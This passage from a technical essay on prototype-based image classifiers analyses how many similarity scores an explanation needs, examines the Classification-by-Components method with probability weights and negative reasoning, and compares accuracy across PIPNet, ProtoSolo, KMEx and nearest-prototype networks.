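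Soria and colleagues credit PIPNet with the shortest lists on all three collections, but TesNet's list is shorter on pets (16, versus 30 for PIPNet). Sparse, non-negative weights clearly help on birds, but a list can also be short without them.

### Why the lists are long

Unequal output weights are only part of the cause, because adding up many prototypes already makes long lists necessary. Suppose each class has ten prototypes, with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others. If all the listed prototypes belong to the predicted class, a rival could still score t on each of its own ten. The list passes only if

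$$\sum_{k\in E}s_k > 10\,t$$

One prototype can never meet this condition, since t is not greater than 10t. Two can meet it only if the best match scores more than nine times as high as the second. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the three scores shown add up to 16.9 points and the third is roughly 4, so a rival species could still have about 40 points. The need to read many scores is therefore evidence against summing over many prototypes, and only indirectly against unconstrained weights.

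With these equal weights, however, ten prototypes would always be enough if the ten highest scores all belonged to the predicted class and were not all the same, so lists of several hundred must have another cause. Soria and colleagues suggest a "disorganized" latent space, in which the prototypes of different classes are not clearly separated. Prototypes of many species would then score highly for the same bird, and the list would have to include them.

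Very small weights can also lengthen the list of scores a reader needs. Suppose t is 4 and each of 2,000 unlisted prototypes favours a rival by 0.001, a weight that Schlinge and colleagues counted as zero. In the worst case, together they add 8 points in the rival's favour, about half of the red-bellied woodpecker's lead over the red-cockaded one.

Duplicate prototypes increase the count without changing any decision. If we replace the royal penguin's beak with ten identical copies, each with a weight of 1, every class score stays the same. But all ten copies score 8, so the algorithm must list them before it reaches the neck patch, and the list grows from two entries to eleven. Soria and colleagues did not remove or merge prototypes before measuring, and they note that doing so would shorten the lists. They therefore also report each list as a share of the network's prototypes. On birds,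 ProtoPool and TesNet need a similar number of scores, but ProtoPool's lists cover 30.5% of its prototypes and TesNet's cover 2.9%, because ProtoPool has only about 220 prototypes.

The algorithm can also include more scores than the test requires, because it allows any combination of scores within the limits, even one that no real image could produce. In the first worst case for image 1, for example, the emperor's beak and the royal's beak both score 8, which may be impossible in a photograph of one penguin. Any list the algorithm accepts is sufficient, but it may also reject lists that are sufficient. The reported lengths are therefore upper bounds, and the rejection of a ten-prototype explanation doesn't prove that a real image exists with the same top ten and a different class.

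Geometry can rule out some combinations of similarity scores. Suppose two prototypes are 5 units apart in the latent space and an image patch is 3 units from one and 4 from the other. In three dimensions, the patch must then lie on a circle of radius 3 × 4 / 5 = 2.4 around the line between them (in more dimensions, a sphere). If a third prototype is 6 units from the circle's centre, its distance from the patch is between 3.6 and 8.4, which limits its similarity score.

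The 2025 paper tested this idea and a simpler version that uses only the triangle inequality. The simpler version cut the average list for CIFAR-10 from 41 scores to 9. The CIFAR-10 network describes each image with a single vector, but ProtoPNet for birds uses 49 patches, so the geometric methods must list pairs of a patch and a prototype. Correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, and wrong ones needed all 98,000.

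### Certainty or high probability

A person who explains a decision seldom promises that no exception is possible. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers often criticise worst-case explanations as too strict, and defines a weaker version that must hold with probability at least δ:

$$\Pr\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta$$

Here S is the set of stated features, z is a random input that agrees with x on them, and f returns the class. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict test. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), the weaker explanations can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest strict ones.

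If birds with a royal penguin's beak almost never have an emperor's neck patch, the beak alone might predict the class 99% of the time. An explanation that lists only the beak would then be reasonable for most purposes. But its reliability would depend on which images the network is given, and it could fail on the unusual birds for which a reader wants an explanation. The three papers on prototype networks report only strict lengths, so they do not show how many scores would be enough for 95% or 99% reliability.

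### One prototype is enough under the nearest-prototype rule

Under the nearest-prototype rule, a list with only the top prototype always passes the strict test, unless a prototype of another class ties with it. Suppose the list contains one prototype, p, with a score of v. An input fits the list if p scores v and no other prototype scores higher. Without a tie, the rule returns p's class for every such input.

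This result follows from the definitions. Soria and colleagues do not report it, and their experiments cover only networks that end in a weighted sum. The proof holds for any number of classes and prototypes. It also holds when prototypes have separate distance scales, as long as the rule picks the highest similarity score.

The rule would classify both penguin images as royal penguins, because the royal's beak has the highest score in both. The explanation would be sufficient for image 2 as well, but the classification would be wrong if that bird is an emperor. An explanation that passes the test determines the class, but the class may still be incorrect.

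At least in a shallow model, a reader can check a similarity score against the stored example. A reader cannot check the output weights behind a linear layer's class score that way, even though the layer has an equally short guarantee, that the chosen class has the highest class score. This difference answers the objection that the proof is too easy because the statement that p has the highest score almost repeats the rule.

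The reader also has to trust that the listed scores are the highest, which Soria and colleagues acknowledge their own lists do not prove. Under the nearest-prototype rule, a single distance can sometimes settle the class without the ranking. The 6 by 4 cm leaf in the earlier example is 1 cm from prototype 1, an A leaf. Prototype 1 is 3.16 cm from the B leaf and 5.66 cm from the C leaf. By the triangle inequality, any leaf 1 cm from prototype 1 is at least 2.16 cm from the B leaf and 4.66 cm from the C leaf, so the rule must class it as A. This works whenever the distance from the input to the winning prototype is less than half the distance from that prototype to the nearest one of another class.

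Even a single prototype can still give the reader a lot to read. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call it overly simplistic to treat nearest-neighbour classifiers as self-explanatory, because a neighbour with hundreds or thousands of features may be too complex for a person to interpret. They look for a small set of the input's own features that guarantees the class. In the leaf example, neither length nor width guarantees the class alone, so the explanation needs both features as well as the one prototype. A leaf 6 cm long but 0.4 cm wide would be a C, and one 4 cm wide but 9 cm long would be a B.

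Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the class is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With a single nearest neighbour, a computer can still quickly find a set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, at least for the common distances they studied. If three or more neighbours vote and the features are binary, even checking whether a given set guarantees the class becomes hard. That check remains fast with Euclidean distance and a fixed number of neighbours.

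## Output weights constrained to act as probabilities

Saralajew and colleagues propose Classification-by-Components (CBC) as a remedy. Its output weights come from a small probability model of which patterns a member of the class should and should not contain. These patterns, called "components", are prototypes that belong to no class, so any class can use any of them. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues introduced the method in *Classification-by-Components* (2019), and the 2024 paper repaired a flaw in it.

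### The class score as a probability of agreement

In the 2024 version, the detection probability $d_k(x)$ is the similarity score of prototype k, a number between 0 and 1. The requiredness $r_{ck}$ is the probability that a member of class c must contain pattern k, so a requiredness of 0 means the pattern must be absent. The prior $b_{ck}$ is the share of class c's score that depends on prototype k, and the priors of each class add up to 1.

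Now draw one prototype at random according to the priors of class c. Draw whether the class requires it, with probability $r_{ck}$, and whether the input contains it, with probability $d_k$. The class score is the probability that the two draws agree, meaning that the pattern is required and present, or that it should be absent and is:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{ck}\,\big[\,r_{ck}\,d_k + (1-r_{ck})(1-d_k)\,\big]$$

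The 2019 paper illustrates the idea with the digit 1, which needs a vertical bar and must not have curves, while a stroke at the foot is optional. With invented numbers, the calculation for one image looks like this:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Requiredness | Prior | Agreement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
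| Foot stroke | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The class score for "1" is 0.82. The foot stroke contributes 0.05 for any image, because a requiredness of 0.5 fixes the probability of agreement at 0.5. Setting a prototype's prior to 0 is a cleaner way to make it irrelevant. The classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score.

Multiplying out the bracket turns the formula into an ordinary linear output layer with a bias:

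$$p_c(x) = \sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,d_k + \beta_c, \qquad \alpha_{ck} = b_{ck}(2r_{ck}-1), \qquad \beta_c = \sum_k b_{ck}(1-r_{ck})$$

For the digit 1, the output weights are 0.5, −0.4 and 0 and the bias is 0.45, which again gives 0.45 − 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.82. CBC is therefore an RBF network in which the absolute values of a class's weights cannot add up to more than 1, and the bias cannot be trained separately because the priors and requirednesses determine it.

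The rewritten form contains a negative output weight, which is one of the things people complain about in ProtoPNet. The loop's weight of −0.4 comes with 0.4 in the bias, so together they give 0.4 × (1 − d), which is never negative. This is negative reasoning in the sense that Saralajew and colleagues adopt, which awards points when a pattern is absent. It differs only by a constant from a negative weight alone, which takes points away when the pattern is present.

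That constant determines the prediction for unfamiliar inputs, because the class with the largest bias wins. In CBC, this is the class that relies most on absences. Without negative reasoning there is no bias, so an unfamiliar input scores near 0 for every class, as in PIPNet.

### Full confidence from almost no evidence

The 2019 version had no class-specific priors. For each class and prototype it had three probabilities that added up to 1. One was for positive reasoning ($r^+$, the pattern must be present), one for negative reasoning ($r^-$, it must be absent) and one for "indefinite" reasoning ($r^0$, it does not matter). The class score was the probability of agreement among the prototypes that do matter:

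$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \big[r^+_{ck}\,d_k + r^-_{ck}(1-d_k)\big]}{\sum_k \big[r^+_{ck} + r^-_{ck}\big]}$$

Because of the denominator, the classifier can report complete confidence based on patterns that have almost no probability of being relevant. Suppose $r^+$ is 0.9 for the bar, $r^-$ is 0.6 for the loop, and an image has a perfect bar and no loop. The score is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. Dividing both probabilities by 1,000 and moving the remainder to indefinite reasoning gives 0.0015 / 0.0015, which is still 1.

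This is another form of the arbitrary scale of unconstrained weights, and it occurred in a method designed to prevent it. Saralajew and colleagues also attribute poor training to it, because many flawed settings give the same perfect output. When they trained the 2019 version on MNIST without a neural network in front, all its prototypes of a zero were identical, and it had none for four, five, eight or nine. Its probabilities for those four digits were almost the same, so its choice among them was close to a guess. Its accuracy was about 70%.

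Their repair removes indefinite reasoning and the denominator and adds the priors. Since a class's priors must add up to 1, one prototype can count for more only if another counts for less. The program learns two numbers per class and prototype, one for presence and one for absence, and passes all of a class's numbers through a softmax so that they add up to 1. On MNIST with squared Euclidean distance, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 87.4%. The repaired version still learned some duplicate prototypes, but it also found and used different writing styles of the same digit.

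### What a score between 0 and 1 tells the reader

Every class now has the same maximum score, 1. That score means that each prototype with a prior above 0 was fully present if the class requires it and fully absent if the class excludes it. PIPNet's plain totals have no shared maximum. Training can also no longer raise the scores by enlarging all the weights.

The weights also become comparable across classes, because each is a share of a whole. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the priors differ between bird species. The black-footed albatross's priors differed from those of two auklet species at least four times as much as from those of the Laysan albatross, its close relative. So related species tend to share prototypes.

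A score of 0.8 is the probability of agreement in the random draw described above, but it does not mean that the class is correct in 80% of cases. The scores of different classes need not add up to 1, and an image can score 0.8 for two digits at once. In one of the 2019 MNIST networks by Saralajew and colleagues, most digits received a fairly high score for any image because the patterns it compared often overlapped by about half. The 2024 training for birds requires only that the correct species score 0.025 higher than the best rival. A reader therefore has to look at the gap between the classes as well as the winning score.

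The constraint also still allows some changes to the weights that leave predictions unchanged. Suppose class A has priors of 0.6 and 0.4 on two required prototypes, and class B has 0.2 and 0.8. Moving 0.2 from the first prototype to the second in both classes gives A 0.4 and 0.6, and B 0 and 1. With similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the class scores change from 0.74 and 0.58 to 0.66 and 0.50. The gap is 0.16 both times, and the shift leaves the gap unchanged for every other input too. The loss that Saralajew and colleagues use for CBC depends only on this gap, so training does not favor either set of priors. Yet prototype 1 carries a fifth of the weight for B under the first set and is irrelevant to B under the second. An unconstrained layer allows more changes of this kind, because with the constraint every class must have a positive prior on the prototype that loses weight.

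### The closest prototype can still lose

Even with probability weights, the most similar prototype does not necessarily determine the class. If a class requires two prototypes with priors of 0.1 and 0.9, and their similarity scores are 0.9 and 0.5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.45, so the less similar prototype counts five times as much as the more similar one.

With only two prototypes, both of them required, this cannot overturn the decision in favour of the wrong one. Since each class's priors add up to 1, the difference between two class scores is

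$$p_A - p_B = (b_{A1}-b_{B1})(d_1-d_2)$$

so the class with the larger prior on the closer prototype always wins. An unconstrained layer offers no such assurance, as the earlier example with weights of 8.7 and 14.1 shows. But a third prototype is enough to break it. Let the similarity scores be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Class A has a prior of 0.4 on the first prototype and 0.6 on the third, which gives 0.42. Class B has its whole prior on the second, which gives 0.50. B wins, although the closest prototype counts only for A.

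Saralajew and colleagues report a similar case in a trained network. For a photograph of a fish crow, they listed the largest contributions to the crow's score and to the raven's. The largest in either list favoured the raven and came from a prototype they could not interpret, but the other contributions outweighed it. They present this as a strength of relying on many prototypes, which is fair for accuracy. But it is an odd defence of a method meant to base its decisions on the most relevant prototypes, because adding up many small contributions is what makes a linear output layer hard to follow.

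I also doubt their expectation that probability weights would have produced a tie between the scarlet and the summer tanager. The constraint fixes the total for each species, but a shared prototype can still have a prior of 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other. In discussing the method's limits, they make a related admission that they cannot explain why the most important positive prototype for a bird matters more than the second.

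### Back to the nearest prototype

CBC includes the nearest-prototype rule as a special case, in which each class requires a single prototype, with a prior of 1 on that prototype and 0 on all others. The class score is then that prototype's similarity score, $e^{-d/\sigma}$, so the nearest prototype gives the highest score if all prototypes share the scale σ. To allow several prototypes per class, Saralajew and colleagues give each class several sets of priors and use the highest resulting score as the class score.

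The guarantee against small changes carries over as well. Moving the input by δ changes each distance by at most δ, so it multiplies each similarity score by a factor between $e^{-\delta/\sigma}$ and $e^{\delta/\sigma}$. Without negative reasoning, the same limits apply to the class scores. The correct class y therefore keeps its lead over a rival c as long as

$$\delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y}{p_c}$$

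With one prototype per class, the logarithm is the difference between the two distances divided by σ, and the bound becomes half the gap between the distances, the same guarantee as under the nearest-prototype rule. Saralajew and colleagues prove a longer version that covers negative reasoning. The short version requires weights that are not negative, but they don't have to sum to 1, because the bound depends only on the ratio of the class scores.

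The strength of the guarantee depends on the distance and the scales. With Euclidean distance and one shared scale, CBC correctly classified 36.0% of the MNIST test digits with a guarantee against any change of size 1, compared with 32.4% for GLVQ. With squared distance and a separate scale for each prototype, the figures were 0.2% for CBC and 32.3% for GLVQ. The bound uses the smallest scale, so one prototype with a very small scale weakens it for every input.

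Training sometimes produces the special case without being constrained to. In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues trained CBC on MNIST with a neural network in front and ten prototypes for the ten digits. In nearly all cases, each digit ended up with strong positive reasoning on one prototype, and the other prototypes were irrelevant to it. When they allowed only nine prototypes, nine digits got one each, and the network recognised the remaining digit, 1, mostly by its not looking like an 8. Accuracy was 99.3% with either nine or ten prototypes. So when the similarity scores separated the classes well, the weighted sum added little, and training turned it into something close to a nearest-prototype rule.

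### Evidence from what is missing

Negative reasoning was unavoidable for the digit 1, which had no prototype of its own. Saralajew and colleagues argue that it is also useful in general. In their thought experiment, two similar classes share N features, and class A has one further feature that class B lacks. If only present features count, A has N + 1 sources of evidence and B has N, so each shared feature weighs more in B's score than in A's. They regard this as an imbalance, which negative reasoning removes by counting the absence of the extra feature as evidence for B.

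In the example, using probabilities as weights leads to a worse problem than imbalance. There are four shared features, detection is perfect, and priors are equal within each class.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A, presence only | 1 | 1 |
| Member of B, presence only | 0.8 | 1 |
| Member of A, with negative reasoning | 1 | 0.8 |
| Member of B, with negative reasoning | 0.8 | 1 |

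If only presence counts, a member of A has everything that B requires, so both classes score 1 and the classifier cannot tell them apart. Unequal priors do not help, because no class can score above 1. Weights that only have to be non-negative can separate the classes. Suppose B gives each of the four shared features a weight of 1, while A gives each of them 0.9 and its own extra feature 1. A member of A then scores 4.6 for A and 4 for B, and a member of B scores 3.6 for A and 4 for B. The tie arises when weights must be non-negative and must also have the same total for every class. A network can avoid it by learning a pattern that only B has, if one exists.

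The examples from trained networks are mostly easy to follow. A CBC trained on MNIST classified an American seven by the presence of the upper right corner and the absence of two circular patterns, which rules out a nine. On bird photographs, a CBC identified a vermilion flycatcher by its slim beak and the absence of the cardinal's broad one. The network also treated the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal. This reflects where people photograph cardinals, and it is useful to know that the classifier relies on it.

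Designers of other prototype networks have mostly tried to avoid reasoning from the absence of a feature. Saralajew and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues do not consider such reasoning intuitive for people. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains PIPNet's non-negative weights as support for reasoning from cases, in which a prototype can only add evidence. Saralajew and colleagues counter with psychological research by Hsu and others on when people rationally draw conclusions from missing data. Doctors rule out diagnoses because a symptom is missing, and a birdwatcher may rule out a species because the bird has no wing bars.

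I think reasoning from absent features is easy to interpret in small amounts but not in large ones. An absence is informative when the reader had some reason to expect the feature, as with the beak of a similar species. The 2019 network for ImageNet used far more absences. Of its 5,000 prototypes, the average class had a positive probability above 0.75 for about five and a negative probability above 0.75 for about 2,782. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the network used the absences for rough sorting and the few positive prototypes for fine tuning. A list of 2,782 negative prototypes is too long for anyone to read, and showing only the five positive ones would leave out most of what the network computed.

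### What the constraint costs

Saralajew and colleagues compared the alternatives on MNIST without a neural network, with 20 prototypes in each model and five training runs. They also tried the tangent distance, which replaces each prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface and measures the distance to the nearest point on it. One prototype can then represent a family of images, such as slightly rotated versions of a digit. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models using squared distances.

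| Decision rule | Loss | Euclidean | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network, unconstrained weights | Cross-entropy | 92.2 | 97.8 |
| Probability weights, no negative reasoning | Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 92.1 |
| CBC: probability weights and negative reasoning | Margin | 87.4 | 95.9 |
| Nearest prototype (GLVQ) | GLVQ | 80.5 | 94.1 |

The unconstrained network is the most accurate under both distances, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretability constraints reduce accuracy. CBC trails it by 4.8 points under Euclidean distance and 1.9 points under the tangent distance. Relative to the unconstrained network, however, CBC makes about 1.6 times as many errors under Euclidean distance and about 1.9 times as many under the tangent distance. Besides having comparable scores, the constrained network learned prototypes that were easier to interpret than those of the unconstrained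 one.

The experiments on birds, cars and pets used PIPNet with its ConvNeXt-tiny network and replaced only the output layer. These figures are also accuracy in percent.

| Output layer | CUB birds | Stanford Cars | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPNet, non-negative weights | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| Probability weights, no negative reasoning | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| CBC | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |

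Here the full method outperforms the unconstrained total on every dataset, so constraining the weights does not reduce accuracy. Without negative reasoning, the same network misclassifies more than 70% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues conclude from both experiments that negative reasoning causes the gain.

### Constraint or loss?

The comparisons do not firmly support that conclusion, because the models in each one differ in more than one way. On MNIST, CBC had negative reasoning, a margin loss and two sets of priors per class. The model it beat by ten points had none of these and used cross-entropy, which may work badly with scores that cannot exceed 1. If the loss applies a softmax to the class scores, as it usually does, a perfect result of 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine gives the right digit a probability of only e / (e + 9), or 23%. The loss can therefore never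 become small, so training keeps making large adjustments for examples the model already classifies correctly, instead of mainly for those it gets wrong.

A set of results in the appendix of the 2024 paper nearly settles the matter for MNIST. In these results, all prototypes share one scale, the distance is squared Euclidean, and some models use a third loss, designed for robustness. When there is no negative reasoning, that loss uses the logarithm of the ratio between class scores, and this ratio has no upper limit.

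| Loss | Unconstrained weights | Probability weights, no negative reasoning | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.9 | 74.1 | – |
| Margin | – | – | 86.6 |
| Robustness loss | – | 91.7 | 92.5 |

Changing the loss function raised the accuracy of probability weights without negative reasoning from 74.1% to 91.7%, practically the same as for unconstrained weights. With this loss function, negative reasoning added 0.8 points instead of more than ten. With the tangent distance, negative reasoning did not improve accuracy (95.7% with it and 96.0% without), though both versions were about two points less accurate than the unconstrained network. So most of the apparent drop in accuracy from the constraint, and most of the apparent benefit of negative reasoning, came from the choice of loss function. The result is sensitive to settings, as changing one balancing factor in the robustness loss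 lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 87.9%.

The comparison with GLVQ supports the same conclusion. A model with probability weights can reproduce a nearest-prototype rule with two prototypes per class almost exactly if each prototype has a prior of 0.5 and the similarity score falls steeply with distance. It still scored 77.3% to GLVQ's 80.5%, so training did not reach a solution that the constraint allows.

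The cause of the large drop to 28.6% on the birds is unclear because no comparable experiment exists for them. Saralajew and colleagues describe that model as a PIPNet with a softmax on the weights in place of the ban on negative values, which suggests that it kept the loss from Nauta and colleagues. Under that loss, a class score of 1 against 199 scores of 0 gives the right species a probability of 2/201, or about 1%. PIPNet uses large weights to get past this limit, which is impossible when the weights must act as probabilities. For the 37 breeds in the pets dataset, the limit is about 5%, and accuracy was much higher, at 69.5%. CBC itself avoided the problem by using the margin loss, which requires only a small lead for the correct class. But the tie between similar classes would also reduce accuracy more among 200 species than among 37 breeds, so the lower accuracy on the birds fits both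 explanations.

Another result from the same paper suggests that a CBC can manage with little negative reasoning. With ResNet50 instead of ConvNeXt-tiny and 2,000 prototypes instead of 768, CBC rarely used negative reasoning and still reached 83.3% accuracy on the birds, against 82.0% for PIPNet with ResNet50. Saralajew and colleagues consider this version's predictions less reliable because it uses so little negative reasoning. However, its high accuracy compared with 28.6% is more striking than this drawback.

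The deep models were also sensitive to their starting values, and Saralajew and colleagues could not reliably train any that placed an exponential similarity function on top of a deep network. The CBC for birds therefore uses PIPNet's presence scores. In the shallow models, the scales of some prototypes became so small that the prototypes stopped learning, even if they had not yet reached a useful position. In one setting, with plain Euclidean distance and separate scales, this left CBC behind GLVQ, with 77.6% against 79.5%.

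## Deep networks that decide by one prototype per class

CBC sometimes becomes a nearest-prototype rule during training, but its design doesn't require this. Other networks allow only a single winner by design. The prototypes can compete at different points, for example within one class or among the detectors that respond to one patch of the image. The most similar prototype is certain to determine the class only if all prototypes of all classes compete at once and nothing rescales their scores afterwards.

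### ProtoSolo's winner within each class

*ProtoSolo* keeps ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity score and its ten prototypes per class, but puts a maximum in front of the linear layer. For each class k, the network keeps only the highest of the ten scores, $G_k$, and ignores the other nine. The linear layer then computes

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,G_k$$

A penalty like ProtoPNet's pushes the weights between different classes towards zero. After training, these cross-class weights were all below 0.005 in absolute value, while each class's weight on its own maximum similarity score was above 1. Each class score is therefore almost exactly that one similarity score times its weight.

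In the paper's example of classifying a Laysan albatross, the best match among the albatross prototypes scored 4.99, which the linear layer turned into a class score of 15.89. The best match among the western gull prototypes scored 1.92, which became 5.11. Dividing the class scores by the similarity scores gives weights of about 3.18 for the albatross and 2.66 for the gull, so the network still scales the two classes differently.

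In this photograph the difference does not matter, because the albatross prototype is far more similar. But suppose another photograph had a similarity score of 4.0 with the albatross prototype and 4.6 with the gull prototype. The class scores would be 12.7 for the albatross and 12.2 for the gull, so the albatross would win even though the gull prototype would be much closer, at a squared distance of 0.010 compared with 0.019. This can happen because ProtoSolo is winner-takes-all only within a class. It compares classes through a linear output layer, where a large enough weight can outweigh a closer match.

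This also limits what a single prototype can explain. By the paper's count, the score of one class depends on one prototype in ProtoSolo, about eight in ProtoTree, ten in ProtoPNet and roughly 200 in ProtoPool. But to explain why one class beat another, a reader needs two prototypes and two weights, and the albatross example shows both prototypes. Under the strict test for a sufficient explanation, the top prototype alone is always enough only if it belongs to the class with the largest weight. If a gull prototype were the best match at 4.6, albatross could still win if one of its prototypes scored above about 3.85, so the reader would have to know that no albatross prototype scored that high.

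ProtoSolo would follow the nearest-prototype rule exactly if all own-class weights were equal and the cross-class weights were zero, because the class with the highest similarity score would then always win. The paper's experiments do not include this version, so its accuracy is unknown.

### What the maximum costs

On Stanford Cars, ProtoSolo was 89.5% accurate, compared with 86.1% for ProtoPNet, and beat all nine rival networks in the paper. On the CUB birds it reached 74.9%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, and only one rival did worse. But taking the maximum is only one of three changes that ProtoSolo makes to ProtoPNet.

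ProtoSolo also changes what a prototype is. A ProtoPNet prototype is a vector that describes one patch of the image across all channels, while a ProtoSolo prototype is a seven-by-seven map that describes one channel across the whole image, showing roughly where one learned detector responds. The network compares this map with each of the image's 64 channel maps and keeps the best match. The comparison does not depend on which detector produced each channel map, so two detectors that respond to different things in the same place can match the same prototype.

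The third change is that ProtoSolo skips the step in which ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a vector from a training image. ProtoSolo's prototypes still end up very close to training features. On birds, their average cosine similarity to the nearest training feature was 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When the researchers left the step out of ProtoPNet, the average was 0.93, so a picture of the nearest training patch would represent those prototypes less exactly.

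The table puts together the paper's accuracy figures, in percent, so that the effect of each change is visible.

| Network | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ten prototypes per class, all added up | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| The same, without replacing prototypes | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| ProtoPNet, one prototype per class | 72.6 | 87.7 |
| ProtoPNet, best of ten prototypes per class | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| ProtoSolo, with replacement of prototypes | 74.8 | 89.1 |
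| ProtoSolo | 74.9 | 89.5 |

Taking the best of ten scores instead of adding them up lowers accuracy by 6.8 points on birds and raises it by 1.3 on cars. Comparing whole maps recovers 2.4 points on birds and adds 1.7 on cars. ProtoSolo's lead over ProtoPNet on cars disappears when both networks skip the replacement step, where ProtoSolo reaches 89.5% and ProtoPNet 89.9%. These comparisons are rough because the paper's ablation, which adds the changes one at a time, does not include a ProtoPNet that sums the scores of ten prototypes. The first two rows come from the paper's other experiments, whose settings may differ.

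The network was no more accurate when it chose among ten prototypes per class than when it had one, though the extra nine show the reader more of the variety within a class.

### Networks in which the nearest prototype always wins

Several deep networks have no output weights at all. An early one comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, and Saralajew and colleagues count it as a deep prototype network with a winner-takes-all rule. Its purpose was to detect unfamiliar inputs. Each class has one centroid $e_c$, an average of its training vectors, and the class with the highest similarity wins:

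$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here f is the neural network, n is the length of a centroid and σ is a scale that all classes share. If even the highest similarity is low, the input probably belongs to none of the classes.

The model always picks the class with the closest centroid, but before measuring each distance it multiplies the network's output by that class's own learned matrix $W_c$. Suppose the output is a single number, 2.5. For class A, the multiplier is 1 and the centroid is at 2. For class B, the multiplier is 0.5 and the centroid is at 1. Both centroids correspond to an output of 2, so the input is equally far from them before the multiplication. Afterwards, the distance is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so the model picks B. The matrices can therefore favour one class over another, much as output weights do in ProtoSolo.

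Such networks used to be hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues made training stable by updating the centroids as moving averages of the training vectors and using a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Their networks matched the accuracy of ordinary softmax networks on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) group the training vectors of each class into clusters and store the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new image gets the class of its nearest prototype, measured with the same distance for every class. The training loss depends on the distance to the nearest prototype of each class, so training adjusts the same distances that the rule later compares.

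On ImageNet, this network was 0.24 to 0.32 points more accurate than the same networks with a linear classifier. When Wang and colleagues required every prototype to be an actual training image, accuracy fell by 0.12 points but stayed 0.17 points above the linear classifier's. So a true nearest-prototype rule can work with 1,000 classes without losing accuracy relative to a linear classifier, even if the prototypes are photographs a person can look at.

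The rule can also be applied to an already trained network. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) proposes KMEx, a method that clusters each class's training vectors and replaces the linear classifier with the nearest-prototype rule, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Gautam and colleagues point out that the result is a new model rather than an explanation of the old one, because it computes its predictions differently.

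Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, measured how accuracy changed when KMEx replaced the linear classifier. With a ResNet34 network, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.6% on the CUB birds and from 86.1% to 85.6% on STL-10, a collection of everyday photographs. It stayed at 99.4% on MNIST.

They also tested whether the linear classifier's own weights could serve as prototypes. For the birds, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and its images was 0.51, compared with 0.87 for the cluster centres. A linear classifier's weights thus make poor prototypes, as Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also found for handwritten digits.

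Half a point is a much smaller loss than ProtoPNet's 6.8 points on birds. One likely reason is that KMEx compares a vector averaged over the whole image, whereas ProtoPNet compares patches. A bird's wing may not be enough to identify the species, but a vector for the whole picture can combine wing, head and tail. KMEx still adds up evidence, because a squared distance is a sum over the vector's coordinates, but a reader cannot see from the distance how much each part of the bird contributed.

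### Votes and sums that resemble a single winner

Boubekki and Clemmensen tried to recover the parts by assigning each patch of the image to its nearest prototype and choosing the class with the most patches. Suppose 20 of 49 patches are nearest to prototypes of class A, 15 to class B and 14 to class C. The image is classified as A, even if the closest match between any patch and any prototype is with a prototype of B. This version was 75.2% accurate on birds, 3.4 percentage points below KMEx.

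Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, describe their network as having a "winner-takes-all" dynamic, but they mean a competition among channels. OPAL reserves five channels, or slots, for each class. At every location in the image, a softmax across all channels makes them compete, so a location that strongly activates one slot cannot strongly activate another. Each slot's score is its highest value at any location. The network then scales the whole list of scores to length 1, which gives a vector z, and chooses the class whose fixed anchor $a_c$ is nearest. The anchor has equal values in the class's own five slots and zeros elsewhere. Because both vectors have length 1,

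$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} z_{cj}$$

where $z_{cj}$ is the scaled score of slot j of class c. The nearest anchor belongs to the class with the highest sum of five part scores. If one class has a single slot at 0.9 and four at 0, and another has all five at 0.3, the second wins by 1.5 to 0.9. The best-matching part therefore does not always decide. Carretero and colleagues present this as an advantage, and prove that if two sets of slot scores have the same overall length, the evenly spread one counts √5 times as much as one concentrated in a single slot.

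Competition between channels helps the reader because it keeps a class's five slots from all pointing to the same patch. On a scale from 0 (the slots all peak in different places) to 100 (they all peak in the same place), the average for birds was 1.7 with the competition and 77.3 without it.

OPAL gives every slot the same output weight, so no class can gain an advantage at that step. But each slot has its own trained weights in the previous step, where the network computes the channels, and enlarging them can raise that slot's score relative to the others.

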